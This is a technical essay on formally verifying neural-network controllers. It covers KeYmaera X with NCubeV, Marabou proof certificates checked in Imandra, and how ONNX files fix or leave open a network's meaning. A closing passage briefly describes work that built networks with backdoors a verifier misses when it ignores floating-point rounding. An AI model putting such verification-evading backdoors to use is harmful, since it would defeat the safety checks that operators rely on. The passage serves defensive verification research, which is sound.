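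However, the two drawbacks are connected. To check for itself that a particular network satisfies ψ, a proof assistant needs a definition of that network, including its weights. Daggitt and colleagues suggest doing this in Isabelle/HOL by replacing the unknown controller in the locale with a concrete function and importing a proof from the verifier. This would remove Marabou from the trusted base but put a second copy of the network back into the proof assistant.

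## KeYmaera X and NCubeV: two proofs joined by hand

With Vehicle's Isabelle export, the user must combine a theorem about every suitable controller with a verifier's result about one network. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) combine two proofs in much the same way in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. The system proof is in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for machines that move continuously under software control. The network proof comes from NCubeV, a verifier they wrote because existing ones could not handle the properties they needed. They argue on paper that the two proofs fit together.

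### A logic for moving machines

KeYmaera X proves statements in differential dynamic logic, whose programs can contain differential equations as well as ordinary assignments. If α is such a program, the formula [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every possible run of α. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the logic with a car at position p whose controller sets the velocity v directly. The car must keep p above 0:

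```
T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [ ( v := *; ?(p + T·v > 0);
                    t := 0; {p′ = v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T} )* ] p > 0
```

Here `v := *` picks any velocity, and the test after the question mark discards the choice unless p + Tv > 0. The position then changes at rate v for at most T seconds, measured by the clock t. The star after the closing parenthesis repeats these steps any number of times, so the formula covers a drive of any length. The proof is by induction. If p is positive now and v passes the test, p is still positive when the controller next acts.

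This program describes a whole family of controllers, because it allows every velocity that passes the test. Such a set of permitted actions is called a control envelope, and any controller that stays inside it is safe. For a network N that reads p and returns v, staying inside the envelope means

p > 0 → p + T·N(p) > 0.

This is the network property ψ, with the invariant from the induction on the left and the monitor on the right. The monitor is a condition on the controller's inputs and outputs that a technique called ModelPlex derives from the envelope. NCubeV searches for an input that satisfies the invariant and violates the monitor. If there is none, the system remains safe when the network replaces the envelope. Teuber and colleagues call this method VerSAILLE.

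### Why the property is rarely linear

The car above can change speed instantly. A car that has to brake needs a distance that grows with the square of its speed, so the property contains squared speeds.

The main example in the 2024 paper is a cruise control. Let p be the distance to the car in front and v the relative velocity, which is negative while the gap is closing. The network chooses the relative acceleration a, where positive values slow the approach and B is full braking. Stopping the approach takes a distance of v²/2B, so the invariant is

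p > 0 and 2Bp ≥ v².

The network may always brake fully. It may coast, with a = 0, only if full braking would still be enough after another T seconds:

2B(p + Tv) > v².

Any other acceleration must satisfy a longer condition, which multiplies a by p and has separate cases for whether the gap stops closing before the next decision. The monitor joins these options with "or", and some contain further choices. The aircraft study produced queries with up to 112 different constraints, nested up to nine levels deep. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, so it could not take these queries as they stand.

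### How NCubeV answers such a query

NCubeV, written N³V in the 2024 paper, starts by adding linear approximations next to each non-linear constraint. For example, when B = 100 and v is between 0 and 100, the constraint p ≥ v²/2B certainly holds if v ≤ 50 and p ≥ 12.5, or if v > 50 and p ≥ 50. The program keeps the original constraint for later.

It then divides the input space into regions that don't overlap, each with its own list of forbidden outputs. For one aircraft case, this produced about 19,000 queries, whereas writing one for every consistent combination of constraints could have produced 39 trillion. An existing linear verifier called nnenum answers each query.

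A counterexample found at this stage may exist only because of the approximation. nnenum returns each counterexample with the surrounding region in which no ReLU changes case, so the network is a single affine function there. Z3, a general-purpose solver, then checks the original non-linear constraints against that function. The check has only as many unknowns as the network has inputs, however many ReLUs there are. This step makes the method complete for ReLU networks, as Marabou is.

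### What the case studies found

| Case | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | unsafe for about 3% of inputs | 87 seconds |
| Cruise control, retrained | safe except at very small distances | 124 seconds |
| Aircraft, after "do not climb" | safe | 21 minutes |
| Aircraft, after "do not descend" | safe | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft, after each of six other advisories | unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 hours |
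| Highway, first network | unsafe | 3.6 hours |
| Highway, second network | unsafe | 1.9 hours |

The aircraft networks come from earlier work on ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing. Each has six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs and gives the pilot one of nine advisories, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Researchers had already proved an envelope for this system in differential dynamic logic, so Teuber and colleagues could reuse it. They considered only encounters in which the other aircraft flies level.

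NCubeV listed between about 5,300 and 49,400 counterexample regions for each of the six unsafe cases. In one counterexample, the pilot is climbing on the system's advice when the network switches the advice to a descent. A near mid-air collision occurs six seconds later.

The safety results for the two safe cases are limited. They exclude the advisory "clear of conflict", as the earlier envelope proof did. They also depend on the previous advisory, so once the network gives a new one, the next decision may fall under one of the unsafe cases. When the other aircraft was allowed to climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples after "do not climb" and "do not descend" too. The "do not climb" proof still shows why completeness matters, because the linear approximation alone produced false counterexamples in that case.

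In the cruise-control study, the team used the counterexamples to retrain the network, starting about 13% of the training runs inside the unsafe regions. After two rounds, the only violations left were at distances below 0.08, where an emergency brake can take over. In another study, a network steered a Zeppelin through random wind for 30,000 steps without a crash, but NCubeV found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of its input space. The dangerous sequences of gusts were too rare to appear in the test.

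The 2025 highway study had a similar outcome. Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that a car on a single lane can avoid hitting the car in front indefinitely, even if its reaction time and braking force vary within bounds. They then trained a network to choose between braking, idling and accelerating. NCubeV found 14,917 counterexample regions. Simulations starting from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which braking would have prevented. When the front car braked hard, they produced 3,593.

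A second, smaller network, trained with more emergency braking, had no crashes in 1,000 test runs. NCubeV still found 11,059 counterexample regions, which led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 when the car in front braked. A few crashes happened even when the controlled car braked as the proof requires, because the simulator's time steps were too coarse.

Neither highway network passed, so there was no network proof to join to the system proof. The envelope was still useful, because when the team used the monitor to override the first network's unsafe choices, crashes behind a braking car fell from 99.6% of runs to none.

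### What a reader has to check by eye

The pen-and-paper argument has a general part and a part that changes with every application. The general part is a theorem that if a sound verifier finds no violation of the query, the system is safe with the network in place of the envelope. Its proof treats the network as a program in differential dynamic logic and shows that such a program always exists, so nobody has to write one out for hundreds of ReLUs. This proof needs to be read carefully only once, since it covers all later uses.

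The theorem assumes that the variables in the KeYmaera X model match the inputs and outputs of the network. Somebody has to confirm this again for each system, by comparing the model, the query, the network file and the surrounding software:

- The order of the variables. The model has names such as p and v, while a network has a first and a second input.
- The meaning of the outputs. The highway proof assumes that "brake" always slows a moving car. In the networks supplied with the case study, "brake" lowered a target speed by 5. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would therefore speed up to 15. Prebet and colleagues found this by manual analysis and trained their own networks instead.
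- Units and signs. The aircraft advisories are in feet per minute, but the range of vertical speeds that NCubeV analysed is in feet per second. For the cruise control, Teuber and colleagues print v′ = a in a diagram and v′ = −a in a formula, and full braking is −B in the envelope but B in the monitor. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, but a reader has to work out which sign the network uses.
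- Normalisation. The highway network reads the car's own position divided by 200, and the front car's position relative to it, also divided by 200. The user has to configure NCubeV to do the same.
- Ranges and extra assumptions. The cruise-control query covers distances up to 100, so the theorem is silent about runs that go beyond that. The highway network can read the states of five cars, while the KeYmaera X model has two. The query therefore adds assumptions about the speeds of the other three.
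- The network file. The original and retrained cruise-control networks have the same inputs and outputs, but only the retrained one passed. Neither paper describes a record like Vehicle's proof cache that would show which file a result belongs to.

Daggitt and colleagues, who included Teuber by 2026, describe this as a "manual pen-and-paper composition" with no mechanised guarantee that the two sides are aligned.

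A mistake can get through even if the file, the variables and the units are all correct. The KeYmaera X theorem holds for every positive T, but an NCubeV query must use a specific value, and the cruise-control query uses T = 0.1 seconds with B = 100. If the engineers later slow the control loop to 0.2 seconds and update only the KeYmaera X model, its proof still succeeds. They may then rely on the old NCubeV result to conclude that the network is safe, although that result covers only T = 0.1.

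Suppose the gap is 6 and closing at 25, and the network outputs "coast". The query allows this, because 200 × (6 − 2.5) = 700 is more than 25² = 625. After 0.1 seconds the gap would be 3.5, and full braking needs 3.125. But the slower loop doesn't act until the gap is 1, when a crash is unavoidable. Both tools' answers are correct, but they are about cars with different loop times.

A generated module like Vehicle's would catch this mistake. The exported network property would contain the number 0.1, so a proof about a 0.2-second loop could not use it. If the engineers slowed the real loop without changing any model, Vehicle would not detect the change either.

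### What the method gains

The method carries this risk, but it gives guarantees that most automated tools cannot. Teuber and colleagues compared NCubeV with four tools that analyse a network and its surroundings together over a limited time. Only one of the four proved anything about the cruise control. It took 711 seconds to prove it safe for 0.1 seconds of driving, from 0.009% of the states that NCubeV covered. NCubeV took 124 seconds, and its result, combined with the envelope proof, holds for a trip of any length.

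Vehicle's car proof also covers unlimited time, but its car moves in discrete steps. KeYmaera X proofs cover every moment between decisions, even when the differential equations have no closed-form solution. The medical-device proof in Rocq, by contrast, starts from a known solution.

The other gain is in the properties that can be verified. Teuber and colleagues criticise Vehicle for accepting only "normalized, linear properties", which they say limits its use for realistic physical systems. The criticism about linearity is fair for Vehicle with Marabou, although fixing the physical constants can sometimes make a property linear, as in the medical device example. The criticism about normalised properties, which have a fixed arrangement of "and" and "or", seems too strong, because Vehicle's compiler rearranges properties into that form for the user.

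The main limitation is network size. The largest networks that NCubeV had verified by 2024 had 270 ReLUs, which its developers consider state of the art for properties that cover a network's whole input space. Vehicle's car controller is far larger, but its property is linear and probably easy to verify.

The two proofs could be joined in software. According to Daggitt and colleagues, other researchers have implemented differential dynamic logic in Isabelle/HOL and Rocq, and Vehicle exports to both. Vehicle's compilation algorithm can also produce non-linear constraints. A future version could therefore send one specification to both NCubeV and a proof assistant that contains the logic, which would remove most of the comparisons between the query and the model. Users would still have to trust NCubeV's answer, including the parts that come from nnenum and Z3.

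## Proof certificates that a proof assistant can check

Vehicle's car proof and the KeYmaera X proofs all depend on a verifier's answer of "unsatisfiable", which the user has had to take on trust. Proving the verifier itself correct would remove this problem, but *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues) describes that as close to infeasible for a program as complex as Marabou. It is much easier to have the verifier write a proof certificate with each answer and to check the certificate with a simpler program. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) presents a version of Marabou that does write certificates. Its authors knew of no earlier neural network verifier that could.

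### A certificate by hand

Take a network with a single node, y = ReLU(x), and inputs x ≤ 1. The output should stay below 2, so the query asks whether y ≥ 2 is possible. The verifier splits on the ReLU and finds a contradiction in both cases:

```
y = ReLU(x),  x ≤ 1,  y ≥ 2
├── active:    x ≥ 0,  y = x    → contradiction
└── inactive:  x ≤ 0,  y = 0    → contradiction
```

In the active case, adding up the constraints 1 ≥ x, y ≥ 2 and x = y gives 1 + y + x ≥ x + 2 + y. Everything cancels except 0 ≥ 1. In the inactive case, y = 0 contradicts y ≥ 2 directly. The certificate consists of the tree and, for each leaf, a list of multipliers that says how many times to count each constraint:

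| Constraint | Active leaf | Inactive leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − x ≥ 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y − 2 ≥ 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x − y = 0 (active case only) | 1 | |
| −y = 0 (inactive case only) | | 1 |
| Weighted sum of the left-hand sides | −1 | −2 |

The constraints require each weighted sum to be at least 0, but the sums are −1 and −2. A checker needs only multiplication and addition to confirm this, regardless of how the verifier found the multipliers. The checker also has to confirm that the tree covers both cases of the ReLU.

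The same test rejects a false certificate. If the query allowed x ≤ 3, the multipliers for the active leaf would give (3 − x) + (y − 2) + (x − y) = 1, which is not a contradiction, so the checker would reject the certificate. That would be correct here, because x = 2.5 gives y = 2.5, which satisfies the query.

### The Farkas lemma

Suitable multipliers exist for every unsatisfiable leaf. This follows from the Farkas lemma, a standard theorem about linear constraints. Write the constraints as equations pᵢ(x) = 0 and inequalities qⱼ(x) ≥ 0, where x now stands for all the variables and every pᵢ and qⱼ is linear. Then exactly one of the following is true:

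- Some x satisfies all the constraints.
- There are multipliers cᵢ and dⱼ, with every dⱼ ≥ 0, for which Σ cᵢpᵢ(x) + Σ dⱼqⱼ(x) is a negative constant.

The two can't both be true, because at a solution the first sum is 0 and the second is at least 0. A checker relies only on this easy half of the lemma. The harder half is that one of the two is always true, so a verifier that reaches an unsatisfiable leaf can always find multipliers for it. The lemma doesn't apply to ReLUs, so the certificate needs a tree that splits them into linear cases.

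Marabou uses a variant of the lemma that suits the simplex method. It represents the constraints as Ax = 0 and l ≤ x ≤ u, where the coefficient matrix A has a row for each equation and a column for each variable, and l and u contain the variables' lower and upper bounds. A leaf of the certificate contains a Farkas vector w, with one multiplier per row, for which wᵀAx is negative for every x within the bounds. Since Ax = 0 implies wᵀAx = 0, no x satisfies all the constraints.

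The certificate doesn't need multipliers for the bounds, because the checker can work them out. The checker adds the rows, weighted by w, and calculates the largest value the sum could have, using the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one.

In the example, the table has an extra variable a for the difference between y and x, and a single row, y − x − a = 0. The active case sets a to 0. Multiplying the row by w = −1 gives −y + x + a, which is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1. The certificate for this leaf is just the value of w, −1. If rounding had changed w to −0.999, the largest value would be −0.999, which is still negative, so the proof would still work. In the inactive case, y has a lower bound of 2 and an upper bound of 0, so in the 2022 format the leaf only needs to contain the name y.

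### How Marabou writes certificates

The simplex method changes the table only by adding multiples of rows to other rows. Marabou records these multiples, so it already has the Farkas vector when a row leads to a contradiction.

Tightened bounds are harder to handle, because a run may tighten bounds thousands of times and storing a proof of each step would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues instead keep two vectors for each variable, one to justify its current lower bound and one to justify its upper bound. When Marabou uses other bounds to tighten a bound, it combines their vectors into a new one that refers only to the bounds in the query and those added by splits. The memory needed for these vectors depends on the size of the table, not on how many times the bounds change.

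The number of splits in the tree can still grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. If a method always produced short certificates, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most researchers doubt.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on four properties of each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou returned "unsatisfiable" for 113 of the 180 queries, and the certificates had over 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per query. The check failed at 77 leaves, spread over 16 certificates (about one in seven), probably because of rounding. cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic, confirmed that all 77 leaves were unsatisfiable, each in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's answers were right. Using cvc5 for these leaves adds it to the trusted base, unless it also produces a proof.

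Writing certificates added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them took about a third as long as solving. The full slowdown from certificates is probably larger, because the experiments ran with several of Marabou's bound-tightening methods turned off. In 2024 Wu and colleagues still described the proof mode as compatible with only some of Marabou's features.

### The checker in Imandra

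The 2022 checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could have the same kinds of faults as the verifier. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a replacement in Imandra, which can both run programs written in a subset of OCaml and prove theorems about them. The checker they proved correct is therefore the same program that runs. Imandra also uses exact arithmetic.

The soundness theorem is that if the checker accepts a certificate for a given table, bounds and list of ReLU constraints, then no assignment of values satisfies them all. The proof is by induction on the tree. At a leaf, it uses the easy half of the Farkas lemma, which took nearly 200 lines to prove in Imandra. At a split, it shows that any solution of the parent's constraints also satisfies those of at least one child. The checker must also confirm that each ReLU split refers to a ReLU in the query. Otherwise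 a certificate could contain a contradiction derived from assuming that y = ReLU(x) for two unrelated variables.

The paper's printed statement about ReLU splits mistakenly sets the upper bound of the ReLU's input to 0 in the active case, which would exclude every positive input. The Imandra code in the same paper correctly sets the lower bound to 0. The misprint would matter in a pen-and-paper proof, but here the machine checked the theorem about the code.

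The theorem doesn't cover rejected certificates. The checker may reject one because of a rounding error in a Farkas vector, even though the query is unsatisfiable.

### Checking bound-tightening steps

A Farkas vector can justify bounds that follow from the table alone, but other bounds depend on how a ReLU behaves. In the example, x ≤ 1 implies y ≤ 1, which contradicts y ≥ 2 without any split. No linear combination of y − x − a = 0 and the original bounds gives y ≤ 1 unless a has a suitable upper bound, so the certificate records y ≤ 1 as a lemma. The lemma consists of the new bound, a Farkas vector for the old bound, and the name of the rule that derives the new bound from the old one.

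The checker recalculates the old bound from its vector and then tests whether the new bound follows by a permitted rule. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the Imandra paper, gives eight such rules for ReLU.

The rules need proofs of their own, because a small mistake in one could make the checker unsound. For example, the rule "if x ≤ c, then y ≤ c" is correct for c = 1 but wrong for c = −1, where it would conclude that y ≤ −1 although the true output is 0. The Imandra checker implements the rules, but its soundness theorem doesn't cover them yet, so Desmartin and colleagues turned off the corresponding steps in Marabou for their tests. This is a serious limitation, because they describe those steps as key to verifying larger networks.

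### What exact checking costs

The tests used a network that predicts collisions between two vehicles and a set of robot controllers. All times are averages per query.

| | Collision prediction | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs in the network | 137 | 32 |
| Certificates produced | 293 | 213 |
| Certificates checked | 276 | 180 |
| Solving time in Marabou | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Checking time, Marabou's own checker | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
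| Checking time, Imandra | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every certificate. Imandra took roughly 8,200 times as long as the unverified checker on the first set and 890 times as long on the second. But running Marabou and then Imandra takes only between five and six times as long as running Marabou alone.

Desmartin and colleagues left out any certificate of 5 MB or more, which removed 17 from the first set and 33 from the second. They report nothing else about the certificates' sizes. Larger certificates presumably take longer to check, so including the omitted ones would raise the average checking times.

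They suggest that Imandra's checking time may be proportional to Marabou's solving time, regardless of the network's size, and say that this needs more investigation. The two averages aren't enough to test this, because Marabou took almost the same time on both sets. If they are right, a query that takes Marabou five hours to solve would take Imandra about a day to check.

They attribute the slowness mainly to exact arithmetic and to storing vectors as plain lists. The lists look like the more urgent problem for large networks. Each ReLU adds three variables and two rows to the table, so a network with 137 ReLUs needs a table with over 110,000 entries. If all 20,000 nodes of Vehicle's car controller are ReLUs, its table would have about 2.4 billion entries, nearly all of them zeros. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the work of checking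 a Farkas certificate can grow in proportion to the number of non-zero entries and the length of the numbers. A checker that stored only the non-zero entries would therefore avoid most of the slowness the lists cause.

### Smaller certificates and other verifiers

Shortening the certificate also speeds up checking. The methods in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) made certificates 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verification time. Certificates can also help the search. A Farkas vector shows which constraints produced a contradiction, so the verifier can avoid other branches that contain the same ones. Isac and colleagues proposed this in 2022, and *PICID* (2025) develops it into a method of learning from proofs.

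*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes verifying a smaller network in place of the original. The method uses CORA, a toolbox that merges nodes whose values lie in similar ranges. Suppose an output is h₁ + h₂ + h₃, and h₂ and h₃ always lie between 0.4 and 0.5 on the allowed inputs. CORA can remove these two nodes and write the output as h₁ plus an unknown number between 0.8 and 1. If h₁ is at most 0.9, the smaller network's output is at most 1.9, and so is the original's.

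The certificate then combines Marabou's proof that the query is unsatisfiable for the smaller network with a separate proof that the smaller network allows every output the original can produce. Together they imply that the query is unsatisfiable for the original. If the smaller network has a counterexample that the original doesn't share, CORA makes the smaller network more precise and the process repeats.

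A faster verifier without proof support can search for a smaller network that passes verification, since Marabou only has to write a certificate once one has passed. Elboher and colleagues expect much smaller certificates, but they call the work preliminary and leave the evaluation for later. The smaller network is another representation of the original, but it comes with a proof of how the two are related.

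Verifiers other than Marabou could also produce Farkas vectors. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) points out that many verifiers already compute linear bounds and rule out regions by linear reasoning. It proposes a certificate format that any of them could write, with exact fractions as multipliers. The certificates can prove contradictions or justify new constraints, such as a tighter bound, and a checker can confirm both with exact arithmetic.

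### From the constraint table to the ONNX file

The Imandra theorem is about a table, some bounds and a list of ReLU constraints, not the ONNX file. Suppose the file contains the network y = ReLU(x + 2), but a bug in Marabou's file reader drops the 2. The table then describes y = ReLU(x) and has no solution, so Imandra correctly accepts the certificate from the beginning of this section. But the network in the file returns 3 when x = 1.

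Marabou also simplifies the query before it starts recording a proof. Isac and colleagues say that their method doesn't support this preprocessing, so the certificate begins with the simplified table. If preprocessing wrongly tightened a bound from x ≤ 3 to x ≤ 1, the checker couldn't detect the error. Sometimes preprocessing solves the whole query and Marabou produces no certificate, as happened for some queries in the Imandra tests.

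To extend the guarantee to the file, someone would have to prove three things:

- The original table has a solution for exactly those inputs and outputs that the ONNX file relates.
- Preprocessing doesn't remove any solutions.
- The bounds and output constraints express the property that the user wanted to verify.

For a network of fully connected ReLU layers, the first proof looks manageable because each node's row contains its incoming weights, and a fraction can represent a 32-bit weight exactly. Other operators would each need a precise definition, and the rounding in the deployed network is a separate problem. The preprocessor could produce its own certificate, since a Farkas vector can justify a tighter bound and an equation can justify merging two variables.

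Neither Marabou's checker nor the one in Imandra provides these proofs. The ONNX converter that Aleksandrov and Völlinger use has a core that is proved correct, but it produces a network in Coq and has no connection to Marabou's table.

Vehicle doesn't use certificates yet. Desmartin and colleagues plan to extend their theorem from tables to queries about networks, and then to Vehicle specifications using a compiler with its own correctness proof.

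Imandra would be a natural place to start, since Vehicle already exports to it. Someone would have to define the exported controller as the function that the table describes. This would put the weights back into the proof assistant, but software could generate a new copy of them from the ONNX file for each check.

Retraining changes the table, so the old certificate no longer proves anything about the current network. However, a checker can try the old tree and multipliers on the new table, which may avoid another search. If retraining changes the example to y = ReLU(1.1x), the multipliers for the active leaf give at most 1.1 − 2 = −0.9, which is still negative, and the inactive leaf is unaffected, so the new network passes. If the weight becomes 2.5, the same calculation gives 0.5 and the check fails. The team then has to run Marabou again, which would find a counterexample such as x = 1.

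## What an ONNX file fixes and what it leaves open

Vehicle treats one ONNX file as the network, and a certificate from Marabou applies to that network only if Marabou's constraint table matches the file. Vehicle and the certificate therefore both depend on what the file means. An ONNX file fixes the structure of a network and normally the value of every weight. It doesn't fix the order in which a computer adds numbers, how the computer rounds them, or what the inputs represent.

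### Inside the file

The toy network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) needs only three operator calls. Written as text, its file might contain the following:

```
opset    13
input    x   float32 [1, 1]
weights  W1  float32 [1, 2]  =  1  -1
         W2  float32 [2, 1]  =  1  -1
h = MatMul(x, W1)
r = Relu(h)
y = MatMul(r, W2)
output   y   float32 [1, 1]
```

The first matrix multiplication produces x and −x, and the second subtracts one ReLU's result from the other's.

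In ONNX's specification, each operator call is a node and the stored weights are initializers. Nodes refer to each other's results by name. Each node must come after the nodes whose results it uses, so the graph cannot contain a loop. Every tensor has a shape and an element type, which here is 32-bit floating point. The file also has descriptive fields, such as the name and version of the program that wrote it.

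ONNX stores an operator's constants as attributes, such as the small slope, often 0.01, by which leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs. A real-valued attribute is a 32-bit floating-point number, and the nearest one to 0.01 is about 0.0099999998. Someone who copies the network into a proof assistant and writes the slope as 1/100 has defined a slightly different function.

An ONNX file can also list a weight as an input. The stored value is then only a default, and the software that runs the network may let the caller replace it. If a verifier treats the weight as a constant, its proof doesn't cover runs where the caller supplies a different value.

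### What the operators mean

The opset number determines which version of each operator the file uses. ONNX's versioning rules forbid changing the meaning of a published operator. Changing how `MatMul` behaves therefore requires publishing a new version in a new opset, and a file that declares opset 13 still uses the old version.

The rules exempt clarifications from needing a new opset if they resolve an ambiguity in line with what most software already does. The developers of two programs can therefore interpret an ambiguous sentence differently and both claim to support the same opset.

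Such details can change results, as recent ONNX release notes show. Release 1.21.0 corrected integer division so that it discards the fraction, which makes −7 divided by 2 equal to −3, whereas rounding down would give −4. Release 1.22.0 corrected the order of steps in `Attention`, an operator that language models rely on. The operator scores each position in a text and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. A mask can set the score of a forbidden position to minus infinity, so that its weight is 0. An optional cap squeezes all scores into a range, say from −2 to 2. The corrected order applies the cap before the mask. If a program applies the cap after the mask, the forbidden position gets a score of −2 and, next to a single allowed position with a score of 0, about 12% of the weight.

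Many of ONNX's operator definitions are also informal. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that ONNX has no formal semantics. In 2024 the ONNX documentation defined convolution, the main operation in image networks, in one sentence: "The convolution operator consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". For several other operators, the documentation refers readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow.

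To compute a convolution, mathematicians reverse the filter before multiplying, while machine learning software usually doesn't. With an input of (3, 5) and a filter of (1, 0), a mathematician gets 5 and the software gets 3. This rarely causes trouble, because people who implement ONNX know which convention to use. But someone who defines convolution in a proof assistant has no official formula to check the definition against. The car controller needs only matrix multiplication, addition and ReLU, which are much less likely to be misunderstood.

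The operators also keep changing. *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) reports 18 opsets by 2023, with 149 operator additions and 217 operator updates. Fehlner announced opset 26 in April 2026 in *ONNX v1.21.0 Released*, and ONNX's *API Reference* now shows opset 28.

### From PyTorch to the verifier

When a team trains a small controller in PyTorch, exports it to ONNX and gives the file to a verifier, the function the network computes can change at several points.

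Some exporters run the model once on a sample input and record the operations. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) explains that such a recording can miss parts of the program that this run didn't use. Suppose the model's Python code contains a safety rule that returns 0 whenever the input is above 10. If the sample input is 1, the exported graph won't contain the rule. A model can also be exported in the wrong mode. Dropout, for example, switches off random nodes during training and should be inactive in the finished network, but exporting in training mode can leave it active.

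A correct exporter can write a layer Wx + b either as a single `Gemm` node or as a `MatMul` node followed by an `Add` node. The two versions define the same function on real numbers, but the files are different.

Cordeiro and colleagues observe that most verification papers assume that a result about the exported network also holds for the original. ONNX has no translation back to the original that would justify this. If the exported file lacks a safety rule and the team deploys the PyTorch program, the verifier's result does not apply to that program. If the car runs the ONNX file, as Vehicle intends, the network still lacks the rule, but it is the same network that the verifier analysed, so the proof applies to it. This is a good reason to make the exported file canonical instead of the PyTorch program.

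The verifier may not accept the file as it is. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), ONNX had 193 operators, and CAISAR, which passes specifications to several verifiers, supported a subset of opset 13. That opset dates from release 1.8.0, and ONNX had reached opset 25 by release 1.20.0. A team with a newer file may have to export the network again or convert it to an older opset. ONNX provides a converter, but its developers don't have to support converting new operators to older opsets.

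If the verifier doesn't support an operator at all, the team may rewrite the network. For example, it can replace max(a, b) with a + ReLU(b − a), since the two expressions are equal for all real a and b. In either case, the verifier now checks a different file from the one the car runs. The team should then deploy the rewritten file or prove that the two agree.

The verifier's own reader can also introduce mistakes, because its developers usually write separate code for each kind of layer, which Cordeiro and colleagues call tedious and error-prone. The file itself may also be invalid. According to ONNX's security documentation, loading a model doesn't run the official checker, and even a model that passes may contain nodes that violate the specification.

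Finally, an ONNX file usually doesn't record what the inputs mean. The car's scaling from metres is one example. For an image network, the file may declare an input with three colour channels, but the type is the same whether red or blue comes first. ONNX recommends giving a model a new major version number if its input changes from colour images to black and white ones, but a program can't tell from the type whether someone has followed this recommendation. George and colleagues list preprocessing, padding and tensor layout among the common sources of bugs in machine learning software. Such bugs are dangerous for verification because everything still runs, but the verifier proves a property of the wrong computation.

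### What a hash can settle

The hash in Vehicle's proof cache shows whether the file has changed, but not whether two programs interpret it in the same way.

Re-exporting an unchanged network can change the hash. A newer exporter may write a different version number into the file, choose different names for the nodes or use `Gemm` where the old one used `MatMul` and `Add`. ONNX also leaves the order of the initializers unspecified, so an exporter could list W2 before W1. The weights are the same in all these cases, but the team would have to verify the network again, which is safe though it takes time.

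A team could avoid some of this by removing names and descriptions before hashing. The program that removes them would then be part of the trusted base, because it might also remove something that matters. Marabou can verify the car in seconds, so for the car, rerunning Marabou is clearly better.

The opposite error is more serious. ONNX lets an exporter store large tensors in a separate file. For those tensors, the main file contains only the separate file's name and, optionally, a position, a length and a hash. If the exporter leaves out the hash, retraining can replace every weight without changing the main file, so a proof cache has to hash both files to detect the change.

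| Change | Hash of the main ONNX file | Behaviour of the deployed network |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting the same network with a newer program | usually changes | same, apart from rounding |
| Retraining | changes | changes |
| Retraining with weights in a separate file | may stay the same | changes |
| Updating the software that runs the file | stays the same | can change slightly |
| Scaling the inputs differently | stays the same | changes |
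| Converting to 8-bit weights after verification | original file stays the same | changes |

The software that runs the file matters because ONNX is designed not to specify how a network is executed. One program may interpret the graph node by node, while another translates it into machine code. ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running ONNX files, also rewrites graphs to make them faster. According to ONNX Runtime's *Versioning*, every version supports opsets back to 7, so an old file should still run after an update.

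The same ONNX file may still run differently after a software update. ONNX Runtime's *Sync optimizer opset versions with CPU kernel registrations*, a change from February 2026, extends several of the runtime's rewriting steps to newer opsets, especially 22 and above. The runtime may now merge two operators that it previously ran separately. The result should be the same in exact real arithmetic, but the rounding can differ.

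### Why the order of addition matters

Near 100,000,000, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect:

- (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0
- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

The same thing can happen inside a network. Suppose three hidden nodes hold 100,000,000x, x and 100,000,000x, and the output y is the first plus the second minus the third. On real numbers y = x, so a verifier can correctly prove that y ≥ 0.5 whenever x is between 1 and 2. If the car's software adds from left to right, the output for x = 1 is 0 and the property is false, but if it subtracts the large numbers first, the output is 1. An ONNX file doesn't specify the order, so both programs execute the file correctly.

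Few networks have weights like these. In ordinary networks, the differences are usually in the last digits and matter only when the output is very close to the limit. But a complete verifier can prove a property that holds by an arbitrarily small margin, so a proof alone doesn't show that the margin exceeds the rounding error.

Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that this can defeat verification in practice. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, Jia and Rinard's algorithm starts from a safety result over real numbers and searches for a floating-point input that violates it. They used it to refute claims of robustness, meaning that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer. Zombori and colleagues constructed networks with backdoors that a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding. The network with the large weights shows how this is possible, because an attacker could make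 a real-valued analysis and the running program disagree about whole groups of nodes.

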